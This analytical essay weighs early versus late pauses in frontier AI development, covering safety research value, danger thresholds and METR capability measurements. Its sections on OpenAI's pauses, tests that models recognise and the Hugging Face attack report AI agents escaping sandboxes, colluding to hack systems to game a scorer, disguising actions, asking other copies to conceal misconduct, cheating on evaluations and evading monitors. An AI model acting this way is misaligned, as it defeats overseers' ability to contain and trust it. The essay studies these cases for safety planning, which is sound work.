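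OpenAI's September pause began when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. To test its repairs, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. In a separate pilot review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

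These cases support only part of what Grace says about stopping. OpenAI could halt risky work almost immediately once it knew what had happened. Anthropic took about three months to notice its first break-in, and began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. A company that plans to stop at the last moment should therefore worry more about the time it takes to notice danger than the time it takes to switch off a training run. Restarting safely took longer than stopping, which also matters for a short late pause because time spent on repairs reduces the lead.

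### Anthropic's delay in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead by pausing for that long.

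The delay was only partial, because smaller research runs continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable had already moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

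Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, even a company whose chief executive openly wants a slower pace managed only about a fifth of the wait he recommends. Grace's opponents could argue that this proves early slowing by one company is too hard to sustain. But the same pressure would apply in crunch time, probably more strongly, so it is also a reason to doubt that a company will stop later.

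### From one company to an industry

These pauses are weak evidence of how fast a whole industry could stop. OpenAI's managers control its computers and could decide for themselves what to halt. A government would have to define which work must stop, make every company comply and check that none was cheating. An international pause would require countries that distrust one another to do all of this together. Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company, which can decide on its own to put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which requires coordination that others can verify.

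The companies didn't pause together. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company kept some training going, so the length of a pause doesn't measure how much the pause delayed more capable AI.

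Pauses of a few weeks are too short to test most of the objections to slowing now. In two weeks, chips improve very little and a rival several months behind can't catch up. Few voters would have noticed a delay in reinforcement learning, let alone turned against AI safety because of it. Investors and staff could expect work to resume soon, whereas a pause with no end date would give them much stronger reasons to resist.

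The pauses also don't show whether stopping gets easier with practice. OpenAI's September pause began about three weeks after it restarted its largest run, and seems to have covered more of its work than the summer pause. Grace might have predicted this, but an escape from a research system would have given OpenAI reason to stop even if it had never paused before.

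## How much more a late year of research is worth

Someone who can have either an early slowdown or a late one should compare how much safety research each would yield. The late one yields more when

late length × late weight × chance > early length,

where the chance is the probability that the late slowdown happens and that researchers can use the time.

For example, losing one early year of research to gain half a late year breaks even if the half-year is certain and a late year is worth twice as much as an early one. If the half-year has only a 50% chance of happening, a late year has to be worth four times as much.

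The table shows how many early months a three-month late slowdown is worth.

| Late weight | Certain to happen | Even chance | One chance in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 6 |

If a late month of research is worth five early ones, a three-month slowdown late on is worth fifteen early months. If that slowdown has only a 50% chance of happening, its expected value falls to seven and a half early months. At a 20% chance it falls to three, so waiting gains nothing over a three-month slowdown today.

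Researchers also have to be able to use the time. A company that spends one of its three months rebuilding its security has two left for research. At a late weight of five and an even chance, those two months are worth five early ones.

A higher late weight probably comes with a lower chance of a pause. Researchers learn more from a stronger model, but it also earns its developer more money and is harder to contain, so pausing has greater downsides. Suppose waiting another six months would raise the late weight from five to eight but lower a company's chance of pausing from 50% to 30%. The extra wait would gain nothing, because the product of the two would fall slightly, from 2.5 to 2.4.

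Few people have given a number for the late weight, and those who have, including Christiano and Bostrom, guessed or assumed it. Greenblatt sketched a case he called quite optimistic, in which AI systems speed up research threefold for one year and tenfold for another. He thought integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might remove half the benefit, leaving about six extra years' worth of research. Two calendar years would then count as about eight, which gives a late weight of about four.

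### How AI labour combines with human skill

The same amount of AI labour can imply very different late weights, depending on which of the two models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* is right. Suppose that crunch time will last a year, and that AI systems will then contribute ten units of research for every unit a researcher produces today. An extra year of early work produces one unit and makes her 20% more skilled. (These numbers are invented.)

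If AI labour adds to the researcher's own, the early year is worth 1.2 units, because she produces one unit that year and her greater skill adds 0.2 in crunch time. An extra year of crunch time is worth 11 units, so the late weight is about nine. If AI labour multiplies her skill instead, the early year is worth three units, because her 20% improvement raises output in crunch time by two units. An extra late year is then worth ten units, so the late weight is only about three. It would fall to 1.4 if crunch time lasted three years, because she would use her greater skill for longer.

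One reader of the essay found AI models useful only on questions the reader could almost answer already, because on other questions the reader couldn't quickly recognise a wrong answer. The reader suggested that AI multiplies competence, but that some people's competence on a given question is negative. Such a person would do worse with a stronger assistant, because it would give them more mistakes and make them more convincing.

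Another reader doubted that human supervision would stay the bottleneck for long. They thought a company was more likely to have a capable model and not dare to use it. They would therefore spend the early years on ways to oversee AI, such as monitoring its reasoning. The aim was to let companies use stronger models at the same risk of catastrophe, which would help with every research problem at once. Someone replied that nobody knows how to calculate that risk, so nobody could tell whether it had stayed the same. The reader answered that a company could ask whether its safety team was as worried about using a stronger model with better oversight as about using a weaker model without it.

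Early researchers may also be able to raise the late weight. One suggestion in the discussion was to look for problems that AI can't yet speed up but could after a few years of human groundwork. According to *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, people could use even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda to tell a later, more capable AI what to work on. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment.

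### Work that takes calendar time

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, uses "endgame safety" to mean work that researchers couldn't or didn't do until the last moments before someone runs AI that could get irreversibly out of control (*“Endgame safety” for AGI*, 2023). He accepts that people working at that point will know more than people working today. But he objects to moving resources from current research to endgame safety, because those researchers will be in a severe hurry. If they don't deploy their system soon, someone less careful probably will.

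Byrnes points out that hiring ten times as many people doesn't make most jobs go ten times faster. Conceptual research seems especially likely to take years, and persuading the rest of the field can take years more. Geologists and biologists accepted plate tectonics and evolution only gradually, partly as stubborn opponents died and a new generation replaced them. If safety depends on complicated tools, people need time to design, test and debug them. New recruits need training, and a company that hires very fast has to take less capable people.

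Researchers may also find a fault that they can't fix. They might have a model that reliably deceives people and not know how to stop it. Their attempts to train the deception away might only make the model better at avoiding detection. Or they might discover that the whole approach to building AI was wrong, with no time left to start again. Earlier research could have steered developers towards another approach while other designs could still catch up.

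Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how strongly such work limits the late weight. If AI speeds up most of a project *k* times, but a share *s* still takes as long as before, the whole project goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. With a tenfold speedup, a project in which a fifth of the work resists acceleration goes about 3.6 times as fast. If half of the work resists it, the figure is 1.8. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't get the first project above five. The late weight could still be higher than these figures, because researchers would also have better models to study, but a tenfold weight from speed alone requires that almost nothing in safety research has to wait for people.

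One researcher gave a more extreme example, in which aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. No number of extra staff could complete those four pieces during a six-month pause. AI systems that think faster than people and are good at conceptual work might finish them sooner.

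The share of AI labour that goes to safety also matters. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined three companies with the strongest models, one of which concentrates on safety, so about a third of all automated research is safety research. Two years later, with more companies that care less about safety, the share might be an eighth. Total AI labour would then have to grow about 2.7 times for safety to get as much as before. The commenter saw this as a possible reason to start automating research sooner, but it is also a reason to expect a late year of research to be worth less than it otherwise would be.

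### Experiments on weaker models

People who value crunch time very highly can still think early work is worth doing. One safety researcher argued that today's experiments reveal little about dangerous AI, which doesn't exist yet. The researcher expected 90% of the real work to happen between the training of the first model that could cause a catastrophe and its release to the company's own staff. During that period, delay might cost the company a billion dollars a day, and safety researchers' hours would be extremely scarce. The researcher therefore thought it would be worth spending months beforehand to save days, or even hours, in that period. Spending two months to save two days implies a late weight of 30, meaning that late time is worth 30 times as much as early time.

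The early experiments would help in fairly modest ways. Researchers would learn which technique to try first, build reusable tools and find out who was good at what. The exact numbers in their results would hardly matter.

A critic replied that such experiments could do harm because people read too much into uninformative results, even though someone perfectly rational would lose nothing by running them. Researchers may enter crunch time confident of something false and fail to notice a fatal problem. The researcher admitted that this was a real danger, especially for junior people, who may mistake their seniors' warnings about weak evidence for ordinary modesty. The critic suspected that the seniors were misled too. If the critic is right, some early research has negative value, and it no longer makes sense to express the value of late research as a multiple of the value of early research.

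Another participant thought that particularly good research now was worth as much as research in crunch time, which is a late weight of one. The weight for an average project could still be 30. In that case, people could gain as much by choosing better projects now as by waiting.

Others doubt that newer models make safety research much more productive. One critic saw no need for stronger models because researchers still had so much to learn about existing ones. At the time, most attempts to understand how models work internally used systems the size of GPT-2 or smaller. Another participant thought newer models might teach researchers something about AI's motives, but found it outlandish that they would help with the harder parts of alignment. On this view, people who aren't already experts can't delegate that work safely because they can't tell which of their assistants are competent and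 well-intentioned.

The claim that newer systems add little looks weaker now that AI agents can run whole series of machine-learning experiments. The worry about delegation has held up better, because agents do best on tasks where someone has already worked out how to score the answer.

### Planning for short or long timelines

Some people argue that safety researchers should focus on the possibility that advanced AI arrives very soon, because few others are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher. This argument is about which possible future to prepare for, while the late weight compares years within one future. But the argument also affects how people should value time close to danger, and Forethought thinks it leaves out a lot.

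In a rough research note, Forethought compares futures in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It calculates the value of preventing an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without one. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. A researcher would therefore have to reduce the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good as a one-point reduction on the 2035 timeline.

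Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately could plausibly manage this. It is less convinced about funders, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in so short a time. With more years, people can set up organisations and train researchers, and may have longer to use human-level AI labour while it is still under control. The effective altruism community, which provides much of the safety field's support, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

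This complicates the case for late research, because part of the extra weight given to late years comes from growth in the field, which takes time. If dangerous AI arrives in a year, the field may not grow much before then.

The estimates are fragile. Two people at Forethought made them separately and got similar ratios between the 2035 and 2027 futures (1.29 and 1.54), although one rated the 2035 future about four times as highly as the other did. They said the 2027 future could easily have come out best if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day.

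### Tests of AI systems as safety researchers

In 2026 several groups tested how much safety research AI systems can do. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

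Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score from a separate evaluator, and then tried again. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed on three to five public tests. Agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

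The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also improved results on tests the agents hadn't seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' methods overtook the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

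On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. This is less decisive than it sounds because it compares the best of the agents' many attempts with the average of the humans' single attempts. Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human method. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after a trial, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

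They also tested whether human guidance helped by starting 30 runs with a researcher's idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which is evidence against the multiplicative model for this kind of work. But people had already chosen the faults and built the tests, and every agent could read published human research.

The check on general abilities was loose. On five of the ten faults, the winning method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points but still passed the check, because the drop was within the margin of error. Monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

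In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours reducing the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is closer to what people hope AI will do in crunch time. However, the agent was trying to improve scores on the same kind of automated audit used for the final result, so faults that the audit misses would not have counted.

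The study's second version has a narrower and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Earlier successes also involved problems with a clear score. In April, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help.

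Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on harder faults, which may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. If each test took three days, no agent would finish one in 48 hours. Some safety research may therefore become slower as models improve, which would lower the late weight.

### Open-ended research

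AI agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each main question from two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and a separate computing budget. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

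One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on promising ideas too quickly. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls, so a larger budget would probably not have made them succeed. This fits the multiplicative model, since a human supervisor might have noticed early that the experiments were too small to justify abandoning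 an idea.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when it was run on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5, and the result may soon be out of date.

Agents also struggle to build the kind of tests that Chen and colleagues' agents relied on. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents. The benchmarks were meant to be valid and difficult for current models, so a lower score was better. The table shows Claude Opus 5's scores on them.

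| Benchmark | Human help | Score of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Judging replies to reviewers | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Judging replies to reviewers | Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 65.9 |
| Avoiding dead-end ideas | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Avoiding dead-end ideas | Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 84.4 |

The unaided agent made only one attempt, on a subject it chose, so it is fairer to compare brief and detailed help on the same subject. Detailed help made both benchmarks harder, but by very different amounts, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. Li and colleagues expect the need for human help to change as models improve.

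Together with Anthropic's study, this suggests that each model of AI labour may hold for a different stage of research. Human direction added little once people had built a good test, but it still mattered in deciding what to test and how. If so, the early work most likely to keep its value is learning which faults matter and how to measure them.

### Figures from the companies

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected them in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* for Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

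| Company | Figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work (August 2026), up from under 1% in February |
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input |
| OpenAI | The research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday (November 2026) |

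These figures cover AI research in general, most of which may be unrelated to safety. They also measure activity, not progress. If a day of AI effort were worth as much as a human day and added to it, OpenAI would be getting 6.7 times as much research from each person, but the figure doesn't show that OpenAI is getting that much.

The time Claude spends waiting suggests that people are often the bottleneck. Even if Claude worked infinitely fast, a session would still take 80% as long. But one person can run many sessions at once, so total output could rise by much more than this implies.

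According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems are probably contributing to the speedup. If AI labour had doubled the pace of safety research, that alone would make a late year of research worth about two early ones.

Doubling the speed of safety research might gain researchers nothing without a pause in capability work. If capability work also goes twice as fast, a crunch time that would have lasted a year lasts six months, and the faster safety research only makes up for the lost time. During a pause, researchers would keep the whole benefit.

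None of these studies or figures measures the late weight itself, and no published study seems to. The experiments cover faults with ready-made tests, one academic question about personas, and building benchmarks. They don't cover conceptual work, policy, or ways of catching a model that hides its aims from its developers. Researchers could measure part of the late weight by giving similar teams the same safety problem, with each team studying and getting help from models from a different year. That would show how much the newer models help, but not how much the field will grow by crunch time or whether the teams' solutions would work on a dangerous system.

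## Whether anyone can tell where the danger threshold lies

Even if researchers measured the late weight and found it was five, a company or country planning a late slowdown would still have to start it at the right time. Research becomes more valuable as AI approaches the danger threshold, but the chance that AI has already crossed it also rises. A planner who knew exactly where the threshold lay could stop just short of it, but one who is guessing may stop too late and may learn of the mistake only from a catastrophe.

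### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the quality of the guess. A society can pause only once, and it has a best guess of when AI will cross the danger threshold. If it pauses *d* months before that date, research during the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by

3 × (1 + 4e^(−*d*/12)) percentage points.

The part in brackets is the late weight. It is 5 at the threshold, about 2.5 one year before it, and close to 1 several years before it. If AI crosses the threshold before the pause begins, the risk rises by 50 percentage points. Errors in the guess follow a bell curve, so the true value lies within one standard error of the guess about two-thirds of the time. The table shows the net fall in risk, in percentage points.

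| Pause begins | Standard error of 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the best guess | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 6 months before | +9 | +2 | −5 |
| 12 months before | +7 | +6 | −0.5 |
| 24 months before | +5 | +5 | +3.5 |

A pause that begins on the best-guess date for the danger threshold has an even chance of starting too late, however good the guess is. That risk subtracts 25 points, while the research adds only 15. The best date to start is six or seven months before the guessed date if the standard error is three months, about 13 months before if it is six months, and about 29 months before if it is 12 months.

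At 29 months, the late slowdown is effectively an early one. The late weight is only about 1.4, and the pause nets 3.7 points, compared with three for a pause many years ahead. The society gains little from research being worth more later, because it can't safely get close enough to the threshold to benefit. If the best guess puts the threshold only a year away, with a standard error of a year, the best date to pause has already passed. Pausing immediately nets about −0.5 points, and waiting is worse.

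The example depends heavily on the 50-point penalty for crossing the threshold before pausing. With a standard error of 12 months, pausing at the best guess would beat pausing two years before it if the penalty were less than about 22 points. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is a bet of this kind, since the company probably crosses the threshold before pausing. But the example overstates the value of late pauses by counting their full research value even when they begin too late, although a catastrophe might leave nobody to use the results.

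### More than one threshold

AI could become dangerous by gaining the ability to carry out devastating cyberattacks, help people make biological weapons, automate AI research, or escape human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines separate "High" and more serious "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

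OpenAI's models have not reached these levels in every area at the same time. They were approaching High in biology in June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and first named one Critical that September. Between those two dates, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical in self-improvement.

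The danger threshold is wherever the earliest of these dangers begins, which makes it harder to stay below. Suppose the best guess for all four dangers is the same date, and each guess has an independent error of 12 months. If the society pauses a year before that date, AI has a 16% chance of having crossed any particular threshold but about a 50% chance of having crossed at least one. The errors are probably related, because better programming helps with both cyberattacks and AI research, so the true chance of having crossed at least one would lie between those figures.

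A team studying whether AI would resist human control wants models that are nearly capable of resisting it. If those models can already help someone build a biological weapon, a pause timed for this research would come too late to guard against that danger. In a 2023 discussion of safety strategy, one critic of waiting accepted that slowing down immediately had a real drawback, because smaller developers would catch up. But the critic thought it much worse to wait until the leak or misuse of a single system could cause a large engineered pandemic.

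### What METR can measure

METR publishes probably the best-known measure of how capable AI agents are. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

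In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR was working on longer tasks. METR thought the existing tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public models, but not precisely enough for extrapolation. METR would therefore probably notice a sudden leap in ability, but couldn't say how large it was.

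The following month METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
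|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

We can convert these figures to months to compare them with the worked example, assuming time horizons double every four months. The interval from 5 to 40 hours covers three doublings, or a year. A 95% interval spans about four standard errors, so the standard error is about three months. The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours covers almost ten doublings, or more than three years, which gives a standard error of about ten months. One scoring decision can therefore move the society from nearly the best column of the table to nearly the worst. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

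Even a precise time horizon wouldn't locate the danger threshold, because nobody knows which horizon is dangerous. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In notes published in January, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software and research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. A model's horizon for one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of what it can do in another, such as developing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

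METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but a trend is least useful when development departs from it, and several of the worst scenarios begin with a sudden speedup in AI research.

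METR also cautions that its public figures are an incomplete record of the most capable models. It publishes an estimate only once a model is public, and it skips some releases. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. That delay matters little if capability doubles every four months, but a company might use a model internally for much longer before releasing it.

### How OpenAI found that Astra was Critical

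OpenAI located one of its own thresholds while testing Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of strong test results, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met this definition.

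OpenAI went from suspicion to a decision in less than four weeks, which is short compared with the errors in the worked example. But Astra already existed, so the company had found the threshold only after crossing it. No catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show the threshold was in the wrong place, because a model above it may still behave well.

The tests were also becoming too easy. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of its ability to exploit known flaws, and a perfect score can't show how far a model is above the level tested. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. It also asked experts to assess the model against well-protected software. Their judgement was unavoidable because no benchmark can determine how many systems count as "many".

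OpenAI reached High in cybersecurity about seven months before it named a model Critical. A company that paused at High would have had roughly the margin that was best in the worked example for a standard error of three months. But in February, nobody could have known the gap would be seven months rather than two or twenty.

### Tests that models recognise

Measuring a model is harder if it can detect when people are testing it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

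METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch such obvious misconduct, it would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

Astra arrived less than three months later and fits this description well. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers instructed it to underperform on tests, it could evade the monitors.

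The improvement may well be real. OpenAI changed its training to make Astra respect security limits, and it has not reported Astra underperforming without being told to. But a well-behaved model and a model good at hiding would produce similar results on these tests. METR argued that outside evaluators cannot rule out hiding by testing a finished model, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

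Models that hide their abilities are a particular problem for a late slowdown. If a model makes itself look weaker than it is, the company's best estimate of the threshold is too late. More tests of the same kind would shrink the apparent margin of error without correcting this bias, so the company could become more confident as it moved closer to danger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it switched off safeguards it uses in its products and placed the agents in an environment meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI's first account (OpenAI, 2026), agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold material that would help them cheat on the test.

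Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately were involved between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat, and they spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the results. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had initially said that the agents were after the test's answers, but the investigators found that most of the attackers were seeking information about the scorer.

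The agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded private code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network. The breaches were serious but far from catastrophic, and they don't prove that AI had crossed the danger threshold.

It does show that harm can come before release. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model carried out most of it. A rule requiring a pause before the release of a dangerous model would not have applied to the research model. A rule that began at Critical would not have applied either, since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High and Astra was the first model it rated Critical.

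The test created much of the danger. Based on later experiments, OpenAI believes its product safeguards would have prevented the attack, but leaving them on would have hidden how capable the models were. Companies that want to know how close they are to a threshold have to run models in the conditions where they can do the most damage. OpenAI has since acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

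One reader of an investigator's account asked why OpenAI had not used machines with no internet connection. Stronger isolation would probably have prevented the attack, so it is evidence of poor containment as well as of what the models could do. Companies can improve their containment, but a plan for a late slowdown has to work with the containment they have.

OpenAI had less trouble detecting the agents' behaviour than understanding that it mattered. Axios reported that in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later admitted that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

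Even a specialist investigating the attack badly misjudged it at first. The investigator had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately. The team discovered only near the end of its work that agents were disguising some of their actions in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people would read the same records.

The investigator, writing in a personal capacity, then expected that within six months AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. If so, the threshold for escaping human oversight might come in early 2027. In June, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had given limited capability as the main reason not to fear a catastrophic loss of control from current models. The two views are compatible because the evaluation's reasoning applied only to current models, but together they suggest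 that the safety margin is short.

### Wider safety margins

The worked example supports the wide safety margins that advocates of a surgical pause recommend, but not margins of many years. With a standard error of six months, a society can pause about a year early and still do better than by pausing much earlier.

To choose the margin, though, a society must know how uncertain its estimate is. Suppose it believes its standard error is three months when it is really 12, and so pauses six months early. It nets about −5 points, almost nine fewer than the best possible result. If it instead believes the error is 12 months when it is really three, and pauses 29 months early, it nets about +4 points, about five fewer than the best possible. A society unsure how large its error is should therefore lean towards an earlier pause.

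A margin of capability is easier to put into a rule than a margin of time, because regulators can test capability today. For example, they could stop development when a model's time horizon is a quarter of the length they consider dangerous. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gives eight months' notice. But if AI starts to speed up AI research and the horizon doubles every two months, the same rule gives only four months' notice, when people most need the time.

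One participant in the 2023 debate on pausing thought that a model reliable enough to be a great general assistant would be only a tiny step from a great chief executive. The world might look ordinary just before that step, so waiting for obvious economic effects would be no protection. The participant agreed that it made sense to pause at the last moment likely to be safe, but saw no reason to think that moment was still ahead.

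### Several independent triggers

A society could also agree to pause as soon as any one of several warnings appears. If each of three tests has a 30% chance of missing the danger and the misses are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the tests fail for the same reason, for example because the model underperforms whenever it detects a test, the chance that all three miss the danger stays close to 30%.

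The warnings should therefore come from different kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks, attacks by outside experts, monitoring of everyday use and records of past incidents, which are unlikely to all fail in the same way. In the 2023 debate, a supporter of conditional pauses suggested having at least three auditors test each model and paying them by how much ability they could draw out of it. This would give them a reason to look for hidden skills that auditors who depend on the company's goodwill may prefer not to find.

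More triggers also produce more false alarms. If each of the three tests has an independent 20% chance of going off much too early, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will. People who care mainly about avoiding catastrophe may accept that. But each added trigger tends to bring the pause forward, which is a drawback for people who want a late slowdown because late research is so valuable.

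Some triggers for a halt don't require anyone to measure capability. In its *Summary*, MIRI, a research institute that fears AI could cause human extinction, recommends building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development. Countries could build it before they agree that a halt is necessary, and use it after a disaster that they recognise as a warning shot.

That approach assumes that a survivable disaster comes first and people interpret it correctly. The Hugging Face attack led to a partial pause at OpenAI but not to an industry-wide halt. The investigator also doubted the next warning would be as clear, because future agents could hide better and companies could play down what they found.

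### Pauses that depend on tests

A conditional pause doesn't require anyone to predict a date, but the anonymous company researcher who proposed one in 2023 considered two ways it might fail even if companies complied. An AI system might escape during training or testing, or it might deliberately do badly on the tests. The researcher thought both would be extremely difficult, probably beyond human ability, and saw a negligible chance of either happening before a model passed ten of ARC Evals' 12 tasks.

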